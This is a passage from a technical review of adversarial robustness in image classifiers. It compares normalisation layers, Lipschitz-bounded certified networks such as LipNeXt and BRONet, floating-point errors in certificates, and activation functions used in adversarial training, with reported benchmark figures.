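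They suggest that shrinkage helps by raising the variance estimate, which lowers the layer's Lipschitz constant. The formula makes this doubtful. With 32 images and feature maps of 32 by 32 positions, n is 32,768 and k is at most 0.00012. The estimate for a channel of typical variance then changes by about 0.01 per cent. It changes much only for channels with almost no variance, and it falls for channels with more than about four times the typical variance.

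Shrinking the mean could have a larger effect, and on its own gave 19.57% accuracy under PGD. If s² is the spread of the channel means and these average about zero, the factor in front of μ is close to 2/C, so the layer subtracts very little of the mean. Ivolgina and colleagues did not investigate this possibility. They limited the main attacks to FGSM and PGD. Accuracy fell slowly as the perturbation budget grew. With a batch size of 64, it was 32.05% at 0.03 and 21.70% at 0.1, about three times the usual budget. For a standard-trained network, such a slow decline is reason to suspect gradient masking.

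### Normalisation inside adversarial training

Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation made no difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they trained only on attacked images. This fits their explanation, because adversarial training penalises fragile features directly. The problem arises when training mixes attacked and unaltered images to preserve ordinary accuracy:

(1 − λ)·L(x, y) + λ·L(x′, y),

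where x′ is the attacked version of x. The two kinds of image produce different means and variances, and a single set of stored averages has to serve both.

Xie and Yuille proposed giving each layer two sets of batch normalisation, one for unaltered images and one for attacked images. This works in training, but at test time it is unknown whether an image has been attacked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on ImageNet with a ResNet-26 and an attack budget of 8/255. Using only the unaltered-image set gave 69.71% accuracy without an attack and 0% under APGD-CE. A blend of the two sets with 90% weight on the attacked-image set gave 57.08% and 6.27%, respectively.

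Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation. Their method, NoFrost, keeps the network trainable by standardising each layer's weights instead of its pre-activations. With λ = 0.5, the ResNet-26 reached 70.13% accuracy without an attack and 6.34% under APGD-CE, which is about the best of both settings in one network. The next table gives their ImageNet results for the larger ResNet-50, in per cent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions on an image and its attacked version.

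| Training | Batch normalisation | No attack | PGD | APGD-CE | AutoAttack (fast version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | 76.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixed adversarial | yes | 59.28 | 13.57 | 7.80 | 6.23 |
| TRADES | yes | 49.25 | 14.80 | 9.20 | 6.66 |
| NoFrost | no | 74.06 | 22.45 | 11.96 | 9.36 |

NoFrost's main benefit over mixed adversarial training is almost 15 points of ordinary accuracy. Its gain in robustness is 8.9 points under PGD but only 3.1 under AutoAttack, and in the ResNet-26 it was only 1.3 under AutoAttack. The fast version of AutoAttack runs just two of the four attacks, so the true figures may be lower. Gradient attacks may also work less well on NoFrost, because a momentum version of PGD was stronger than plain PGD against the network with batch normalisation but much weaker against NoFrost, which kept 36.11% accuracy. The small loss of ordinary accuracy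 is another reason to check whether the attack used in training found the worst images. The comparison also leaves out a network trained only on attacked images, where Benz and colleagues' result suggests that removing batch normalisation would matter less.

Tuning batch normalisation's γ and β, which make up a small share of a network's parameters, can also add robustness. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained only the batch normalisation layers of a standard-trained CIFAR-10 network, which gave it moderate robustness. The same training gave no meaningful robustness when the network's other weights were random. Rescaling can apparently turn fragile features into a somewhat robust classifier, but only if the features are useful to begin with. Zeise and Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized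 Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, also focus on these layers, studying how different ways of optimising them affect adversarial training, and both approaches still need attacks during training.

### Layer normalisation in transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and normally use layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each patch by their own mean and standard deviation. It uses no stored averages, so these cannot explain the transformers' adversarial examples, but magnifying small differences still could. If a patch has two features, 1.1 and 0.9, their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so they become +1 and −1. Lowering the first by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 reverses them to −1 and +1. If the features are 3 and −1, the same change has no effect, because 2.8 and −0.8 also become +1 and −1. Layer normalisation is most sensitive where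 a patch's features are nearly equal, and an attacker can look for such patches.

It is unknown whether this matters in trained transformers. Benz and colleagues' evidence against layer normalisation comes from convolutional networks, and Soleymani and colleagues' theorem is about batch normalisation. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of vision transformers that changes only the normalisation and tests the result with AutoAttack. Such a comparison would need a transformer that trains well without layer normalisation, since a poorly trained baseline would repeat the problem in Awais and colleagues' experiment.

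## Networks whose sensitivity is bounded by construction

None of the activation functions and normalisation layers described so far limits how strongly a trained network magnifies a change in its input, because training can increase the weights. Lipschitz-bounded networks restrict the weights as well, so that no layer can magnify a change. One forward pass is then enough to prove how robust the network is at a given image, and training needs no attacks. The best CIFAR-10 network of this kind, LipNeXt, has a certified accuracy of 81.7% for changes of l2 length up to 36/255. But that radius covers l∞ changes of only about 0.65/255, less than a tenth of the usual budget.

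### The margin certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of logits, L its Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm, and M the margin, meaning the highest logit minus the second highest. The gap between the highest logit and any rival is the dot product of F(x) with a vector that contains one +1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. That vector has length √2, so a change δ in the input alters the gap by at most

√2·‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖.

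The prediction cannot change while this is smaller than the margin, so no adversarial example exists within

radius = M / (√2·L).

A margin of 0.8 with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.57, four times the common test radius of 36/255 (0.14). An image is certified at 36/255 if its margin exceeds 0.2. The toy network needed no factor of √2 because it outputs the difference between two logits directly.

The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable within the radius, but not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of networks with bounded sensitivity, stresses that if a network is confidently wrong about an input, it remains so throughout the radius.

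A large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is also large. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which gives it a certified radius of 0.24.

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. This follows from the layer-by-layer bound that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. It is difficult to limit the layers this way without also making the margins tiny.

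### What ReLU loses

When a single score separates two classes, positive for one and negative for the other, the best possible certificate is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The gradient of this distance has length 1 almost everywhere, so a network with L = 1 can match it only if its own gradient does too. Any layer that shrinks the gradient makes the certified radius smaller than the true distance.

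ReLU severely restricts these networks because it shrinks the gradient whenever a relevant neuron is inactive. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a network is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, none of its weight matrices can lengthen a vector, and its activation function works on each neuron separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all meet the conditions on the activation function.

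A ReLU network whose weight matrices each have norm at most 1 cannot represent even a function as simple as |x|. Without the constraint, the network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but its two weight matrices, (1, −1) and (1, 1), each have norm √2. Dividing both by √2 satisfies the constraint but halves the output to |x|/2. The function keeps its shape, but every margin, and therefore every certified radius, is half as large as it could be.

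In practice, constrained ReLU networks keep the gradient large by becoming more linear. When Anil and colleagues tightened the constraint on MNIST networks, up to about 10% of the neurons were active on every training image, and so behaved linearly on those images. Networks that were allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10 reached only about 8.

This theorem does not apply to the tent, because the tent rises and then falls. For |z| ≤ δ, subtracting the tent's output from δ gives |z|. Outside that range the tent is flat, so its gradient is zero. The weights in Rozsa and Boult's networks were also unconstrained, and the networks used batch normalisation, so they have no useful certificate.

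### GroupSort and MaxMin

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's pre-activations into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is known as MaxMin:

MaxMin(a, b) = (max(a, b), min(a, b)).

For the pre-activations (−2.0, 0.3, 1.2, −0.5), MaxMin swaps the first pair and leaves the second unchanged, which gives (0.3, −2.0, 1.2, −0.5). Sorting all four values in descending order gives (1.2, 0.3, −0.5, −2.0). Both results have the same length as the original, 2.40, because they contain the same numbers. ReLU gives (0, 0.3, 1.2, 0), with a length of 1.24.

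GroupSort also avoids the jumps of k-winners-take-all, because it keeps both values when two neurons swap places, and those values are equal at the point where they swap.

A MaxMin network can represent the absolute value function exactly using two weight matrices of norm 1. The first maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), which MaxMin turns into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The second multiplies these entries by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds the results, giving |x|.

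The advantage grows on harder problems. Anil and colleagues trained constrained networks to approximate cone-shaped functions of slope 1 and scored them on a scale where 1 is the best possible. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51 and MaxMin networks 0.87. With 512 inputs, they scored 0.46 and 0.72. Networks that sort a whole layer at once scored 1.00 in both cases, although they are often harder to train.

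### Which functions these networks can represent

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that has a single output and a closed and bounded set of inputs. They first showed that a family of such functions can approximate all of them if it meets two conditions. For any two inputs, and any two output values that differ by no more than the distance between those inputs, the family must contain a function that takes those values at those inputs. It must also contain the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. GroupSort networks meet the first condition with a linear function, and the second by running two networks side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs.

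The proof requires the absolute values in each row of every weight matrix after the first layer to add up to at most 1. Most certified networks instead limit a matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can increase a vector's l2 norm. Running two networks side by side can break that limit because both receive the same input, and copying x into (x, x) multiplies its l2 norm by √2.

The version that people use most is less expressive. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, proved that MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1 cannot represent a zigzag that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −½ and ½, and rises again. The same is true of networks that use any activation function made of two straight pieces. Networks with the N-activation, which has this zigzag shape with learned corners, can represent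 every 1-Lipschitz piecewise-linear function of one variable. However, Prach and Lampert describe it only as a competitive replacement for MaxMin in certified image classification. Allowing the last layer to magnify by √2 also removes the limitation, according to *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023), but this would divide the certified radius by √2.

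ReLU can regain what it loses if the layer has a shortcut connection. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

x → x − τ·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b),

which never magnify a change if τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Set W = (−1, 1)/√2, τ = 2 and b = 0. For the input (0.3, 1.2), the ReLU receives 0.9/√2, and the layer adds 0.9 to the first value and subtracts it from the second. The output is (1.2, 0.3), so this ReLU layer is exactly MaxMin.

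Murari and colleagues proved that residual ReLU networks built from such layers can approximate any single-output function with an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1, so ReLU is unsuitable only in plain stacks of layers. In one version of the theorem, the first matrix may increase distances between inputs, provided the whole network does not. Another version keeps the width fixed and puts constrained linear maps between the residual layers, which makes the network practical to train.

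These theorems give little information about how large a network must be. In *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026), the number of parameters that suffices for an error of ε grows as (1/ε)^q for Lipschitz functions of q inputs. Halving the error then multiplies that number by 2^q, which is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 pixel values. Networks do learn to classify real images, so real image classes must be much simpler than the hardest function the theorem covers.

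### Keeping the weight matrices orthogonal

Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm stops it from magnifying any input, but it may still shrink some features. Suppose a matrix multiplies one feature by 2 and another by 0.5. After the division, it multiplies them by 1 and 0.25, so three such layers shrink the second feature 64-fold, along with any margin that depends on it. A square orthogonal matrix (WᵀW = I) avoids this shrinkage because it only rotates or reflects its input.

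An ordinary training step destroys orthogonality. Adding a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss pulls the weights back towards it, but they never quite arrive, so the penalty alone guarantees nothing. Most designs instead let training adjust a free matrix and compute the actual weights from it. Anil and colleagues used Björck's method, which in its simplest form repeats

W ← W·(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

W stretches or shrinks vectors by certain factors, and each step moves all of these factors towards 1. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one step, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Training used two or three steps per forward pass, and at least 15 at the end.

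Almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers need no repetition. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale each column of the free matrix P by

(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

This changes the matrix's factors from 2 and 0.5 to exactly 1 and 1. In general, it guarantees only that no factor exceeds 1, though training brings the matrices close to orthogonal.

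Other methods approximate an orthogonal matrix with a truncated series or an iterative solver, and the approximation can fail. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, observed that one such method, LOT, could lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic. Their own layer, which they used to build a network called BRONet, computes

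W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which is orthogonal for any V with independent columns. If V is the single column (1, 1), W swaps two features and reverses their signs.

Convolutions are harder, because making the filters orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues apply their formula after a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) leave convolutions out of their network, LipNeXt. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each direction, and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

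LipNeXt also builds orthogonality into the optimiser. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by a small angle a. The optimiser approximates exp(A) with the first few terms of its series, using I + A + A²/2 for the smallest updates. At a = 0.01, this three-term approximation stretches vectors by about one part in a billion. Once per pass through the training data, the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

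These methods do not yet extend to ordinary transformers. A transformer's attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, so their sensitivity has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Training for margin

Limiting L to 1 produces valid certificates, but they can be close to zero unless the loss rewards large margins. Prach and Lampert introduced a version of cross-entropy that does this with two settings, an offset m and a temperature t:

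loss = t·CE(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y),

where CE is the cross-entropy and e_y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class y and zeros elsewhere. The loss subtracts m from the correct logit, so the network has to win by more than m. In their work on N-activations, they set m to about 0.4 and t to 0.25. With two classes, an image with a margin of 0.2 then gets a probability of only 31% for the correct class, although the network classifies it correctly. At a margin of 0.8, the probability is 83%. The offset gives training a reason to leave room for an attack without running one.

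The temperature t sets the trade-off between accuracy and margin size. Without an offset, a margin of 0.2 gives a probability of almost 100% at t = 0.01 but only 55% at t = 1. At a low temperature, an image with this margin soon has little effect on the loss, and training mainly corrects images the network still misclassifies. At a high temperature, training keeps enlarging the margin. Higher temperatures therefore raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower accuracy on unaltered images.

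Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz-bounded networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their loss puts less weight on images whose margins are already large, so that the network can increase the margins of the others.

Bounding sensitivity can also complement adversarial training. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) built an object detector from orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort. They trained it and an ordinary detector adversarially with the same set-up, and their detector scored up to 15 points higher in average precision under attacks that neither had seen in training. They left the part that predicts each object's position unconstrained and gave no certificates, so the evidence for robustness comes only from the attacks they tested.

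### LipNeXt and current certified accuracies

LipNeXt uses an activation function called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of the first fraction β of a layer's channels and leaves the rest unchanged. It therefore preserves the length of the gradient, as MaxMin does. With β = 0.5, it can reproduce MaxMin when placed between orthogonal matrices. For example, one matrix rotates (0.3, 1.2) to (−0.64, 1.06), β-Abs changes −0.64 to 0.64, and a second matrix reverses the rotation to give the sorted pair (1.2, 0.3).

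The choice between these functions matters little. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the same network reached a certified accuracy of 72.9% with β = 0.5, 73.2% with β = 0.75, 72.5% with β = 1 and 72.7% with MaxMin. Hu and colleagues do not report a version with ReLU.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, without an attack and certified at three l2 radii. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

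| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
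| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The AOL network shows the trade-off most clearly. When trained without artificial images, it has the lowest accuracy on unaltered images and the highest certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 108/255.

More data helped at least as much as a better design. Adding artificial images to the training data raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points, while LipNeXt beat BRONet by at most 3.4 points at a similar size. Limited capacity is not the only obstacle, because enlarging LipNeXt without artificial images raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

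*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reported the first certificates of this kind for ImageNet, using a residual design called LiResNet. The table compares LiResNet with later networks. Hu and colleagues trained separate versions of LipNeXt for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | l2 radius | No attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
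| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Results keep improving as networks grow, but slowly. Doubling LipNeXt to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 points at a radius of 1. At 36/255, the larger version is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that was trained with artificial images and has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

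Networks with bounded sensitivity are still much less accurate than standard networks on unperturbed ImageNet images. The standard-trained ResNet-50 in Wang and colleagues' tests reached 76.06%, 19 points more than the best LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10 the gap has nearly closed, with a bounded network reaching 92.7% against about 96% for a standard-trained wide residual network, but only by using half a billion parameters and artificial images.

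### Certified l2 radii and the usual l∞ budget

These certificates concern l2 changes, whereas most of the defences described earlier faced l∞ attacks. For a change a to an image with d pixel values, the two norms satisfy

‖a‖∞ ≤ ‖a‖₂ ≤ √d·‖a‖∞,

an inequality that *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) uses to convert between Lipschitz bounds. The upper limit applies when every pixel value changes by the same amount, as in FGSM before clipping.

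A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the l2 norm of a change can be up to √3,072, or about 55.4, times its l∞ norm. An l2 radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees robustness only to l∞ changes of up to 36/55.4 = 0.65 brightness steps, compared with the usual budget of 8. Even 108/255 guarantees only 1.95 steps. Covering all 8 steps would require an l2 radius of 1.74. With L = 1, that means a margin of 2.46, about twelve times the margin needed at 36/255.

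Converting an l2 guarantee to l∞ gives a weaker result on ImageNet. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.66/255.

The certificate is only a lower bound, so the network may withstand larger l∞ changes than it guarantees. Robustness to l∞ changes of 8/255 does not imply robustness to l2 changes of 36/255, because an l2 attacker with that budget can change a single pixel value by 36/255. Certified accuracy at 36/255 in l2 and robust accuracy at 8/255 in l∞ therefore measure robustness to different sets of perturbations.

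*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) nevertheless describes converting l2 guarantees as state of the art for certified l∞ robustness when the l2 guarantee comes from randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, so it needs thousands of forward passes and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

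Limiting the sum of absolute weights in each row to at most 1 bounds a network's l∞ sensitivity directly. Each logit can then change by at most L·ε, where L is now the l∞ constant and ε is the perturbation budget, so the margin must exceed 2·L·ε to guarantee that the prediction stays the same. (Anil and colleagues give this threshold as L·ε/2, a quarter of the correct value.) They trained small MNIST networks this way with L = 1,000. MaxMin gave higher accuracy and larger margins than ReLU, and at large budgets these networks withstood PGD better than an adversarially trained network of the same design. They add that adversarial training needs larger networks, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

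### Errors in computing the certificate

The margin certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. It also requires L to be at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant. The power method, commonly used to estimate a matrix's spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited flaws in one certifier. The certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

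Rounding inside the network can also produce false certificates. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that made no rounding errors itself, using networks that ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For normally trained networks, the false certificates he found had radii of at most about two millionths. At the standard radii, his search found no false certificates for test images.

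Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a constant of several million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel and the Lipschitz constant stays the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network lost less than two points of accuracy, but 7.9% of its certificates at a radius of 0.141 were false.

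He fixes this by calculating how far rounding could move the logits anywhere within the radius and requiring a margin large enough to cover that as well. The check still takes milliseconds per image. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss.

Murray tested fully connected ReLU networks, not LipNeXt, which trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. In a more precise 16-bit format, he found false certificates with radii of up to 0.009, or about 2.3/255. That is well below 36/255 but far above the 32-bit figure, so a certificate for a network that runs in low precision needs its own allowance for rounding.

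## Activation functions used together with adversarial training

Networks with bounded sensitivity can be trained without adversarial examples, but their certificates cover only small input changes. A less ambitious approach is to keep adversarial training and change the network's activation function. The activation changes described below add about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Switching from a weak to a strong training recipe for the same network makes a larger difference.

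### Smooth functions and the attack run during training

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses this slope twice, once to build the attack and once to update the weights. They compared ReLU with a smooth approximation, the parametric softplus:

f(z) = (1/α)·ln(1 + e^(αz)), with slope 1/(1 + e^(−αz)).

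With α = 10, the slope is 0.475 at z = −0.01 and 0.525 at z = 0.01, while ReLU's slopes at those points are 0 and 1. Because ReLU's gradient is zero at z = −0.01, an attacker can't tell from it when switching on the neuron would help.

To test the argument, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step PGD and a budget of 4/255, then attacked it with 200-step PGD. The ReLU network kept 33.0% accuracy. They then kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the slope of softplus in the backward pass. Robust accuracy rose to 34.5% when they used this slope to build the training attack, 35.8% when they used it for the weight updates, and 36.9% when they used it for both. Because the network still computed with ReLU, these gains came entirely from better training.

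Better weight updates seem to matter more than a stronger attack. The softplus slope made one-step PGD only slightly stronger against an adversarially trained ReLU network, lowering accuracy from 48.7% to 48.0%.

Putting the softplus in the forward pass as well gave 38.7%. The best function was SiLU (also called Swish), z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. It reached 42.3%, 9.3 points above ReLU, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 68.8% to 69.7%. Unlike ReLU, SiLU responds to negative inputs, so Xie and colleagues also designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs. It reached 40.3%, which suggests that most of the gain does not depend on responding to negative inputs.

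The evaluation shows no obvious gradient masking. Accuracy levelled off as the attack took more steps, and an attack with a budget of 16/255 defeated the SiLU network completely. But the attack used in training had only one step, which is where a poor gradient should do most harm. Adding a second step when training the ReLU network raised its robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Xie and colleagues did not report a ReLU network trained with many steps, so SiLU's gain over a ReLU network trained with full PGD is unknown. Their largest network, EfficientNet-L1 with SiLU, reached 58.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% for the best earlier result they cite.

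The advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7. (GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU. Its training error was also 4.1% higher, so the network had trouble even fitting the data.

### Low curvature and robust overfitting

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) thought that curvature mattered more than smoothness. Their paper, *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studies robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising late in training while its accuracy on attacked test images falls.

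Their theoretical argument concerns how the network's score bends as the input changes. Let c be the margin, g the length of the gradient and ν the largest curvature of the score towards the decision boundary. If the gradient points in the most curved direction, a second-order approximation puts the boundary at a distance of

(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

In the toy network, c = 1 and g = 5, so the distance is 0.2 with no curvature and would be 0.1 with ν = 100. For a network with one hidden layer, ν depends on the second derivative of the activation function, so a more curved function can bring the boundary closer. However, ν also depends on the weights, and Singla and colleagues present the argument as an intuition, not a proof.

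They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and tested it with 20-step PGD and five restarts. One experiment used the activation z·σ(αz), which is SiLU at α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its peak second derivative is α/2. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

| α | Peak curvature | Attacked training images | Attacked test images | Gap | Unaltered test images |
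|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00 | 45.24 | 1.8 | 73.57 |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.15 | 48.91 | 7.2 | 80.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65 | 49.60 | 20.1 | 83.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00 | 49.92 | 33.1 | 84.48 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20 | 50.63 | 38.6 | 83.57 |

Low curvature shrinks the gap, but by lowering accuracy on the training images. Accuracy on attacked test images rises with curvature throughout the table.

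Smoothness isn't necessary for this effect. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a constant k, so it has a corner at zero, and Singla and colleagues used the change in slope there, |1 − k|, as its approximate curvature. With k = 0.5, the gap was 4.0 points and robust test accuracy was 48.71%, compared with 33.0 points and 49.47% for ReLU. Smoothness doesn't guarantee good results either. LiSHT, z·tanh(z), is smooth but overfitted more than ReLU. Curvature alone can't explain this, since LiSHT's maximum curvature is 2 and ReLU's is effectively infinite. LiSHT is shaped like |z|, so it differs from ReLU in much more than curvature.

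Low curvature helps most when training runs to the end. On CIFAR-100, the SiLU network finished at 24.29% robust accuracy and the ReLU network at 18.81%. Stopping each network at its best point on held-out images instead gave 25.82% for SiLU and 25.91% for ReLU. Low curvature therefore achieved about the same robustness as early stopping, with slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images.

### A learnable shape for negative inputs

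Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal designed a function that can adjust both its curvature and its response to negative inputs. Their PSSiLU, from *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), is

f(z) = z·(σ(αz) − β)/(1 − β),

where α controls the curvature near zero and β, between 0 and 1, controls the negative side. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, an input of −2 gives an output of 0.52, and far below zero the function rises with a slope of −0.43. When they fixed α at 1 and increased β in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robustness rose until about β = 0.3 and then levelled off. They measured it with the gradient-free Square attack and by the average distance PGD needed to fool the network.

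Other evidence for activation functions that give positive outputs for negative inputs is mixed. In Singla and colleagues' tests, one such function, a leaky ReLU with k = −0.2, was 1.3 points less robust than ReLU. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with six activation functions in *MeanSparse* and attacked it with both versions of APGD from AutoAttack. PSSiLU kept 48.03% accuracy, which was higher than ReLU (47.77%) but lower than SiLU (48.54%) and GELU (49.12%).

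### The RCT-AF family and the range from 4 to 10

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) made almost the opposite recommendation to Singla and colleagues. They found that robustness was highest when the activation function's peak second derivative was between 4 and 10, much higher than in the usual smooth functions.

They varied the curvature with a family called RCT-AF. It starts from the parametric softplus and produces each further member by differentiating the last one and multiplying by z:

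- β = 0: (1/α)·ln(1 + e^(αz)), with a peak second derivative of α/4.
- β = 1: z·σ(αz), with a peak of α/2.
- β = 2: z·σ(αz)·(1 + αz·(1 − σ(αz))), with a peak of α.

Here β is only an index for the members. All three peaks are at z = 0, so a peak of 7 requires α = 28, 14 or 7, depending on the member. The β = 1 member is the function that Singla and colleagues varied. Ordinary SiLU, with α = 1, has a peak of 0.5, which is an eighth of the lower end of the range.

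The functions that Yu, Su and Zhu recommend are in effect ReLU with a slightly rounded corner, and are much closer to ReLU than to SiLU. With α = 14, z·σ(αz) never differs from ReLU by more than 0.02, while SiLU differs by up to 0.28.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training that makes heavy use of data augmentation, and varied α from 1 to 50 for each member. The three curves of robust accuracy differed widely when plotted against α, but nearly coincided when plotted against peak curvature, up to a value of about 15. Robustness rose until peak curvature reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then fell, most steeply for β = 2. The next table gives these networks' accuracy in per cent with a budget of 8/255.

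| Activation function | Peak curvature | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39 | 43.11 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63 | 48.75 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| RCT-AF, β = 0 | 7 | 86.65 | 54.57 |
| RCT-AF, β = 1 | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 |
| RCT-AF, β = 2 | 7 | 86.08 | 54.49 |

(Yu, Su and Zhu list Mish, another smooth relative of ReLU, at 0.362, but its second derivative at zero is 0.64.)

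The best setting beat ReLU by 3.4 points and GELU by 3.1, and was also more accurate on unaltered images. Raising α from 1 to 14 in the same formula added 6.7 points. Curvature predicts robustness less well across different kinds of function. For example, ELU, which is linear above zero and flattens exponentially below it, has twice SiLU's peak curvature but was five points less robust.

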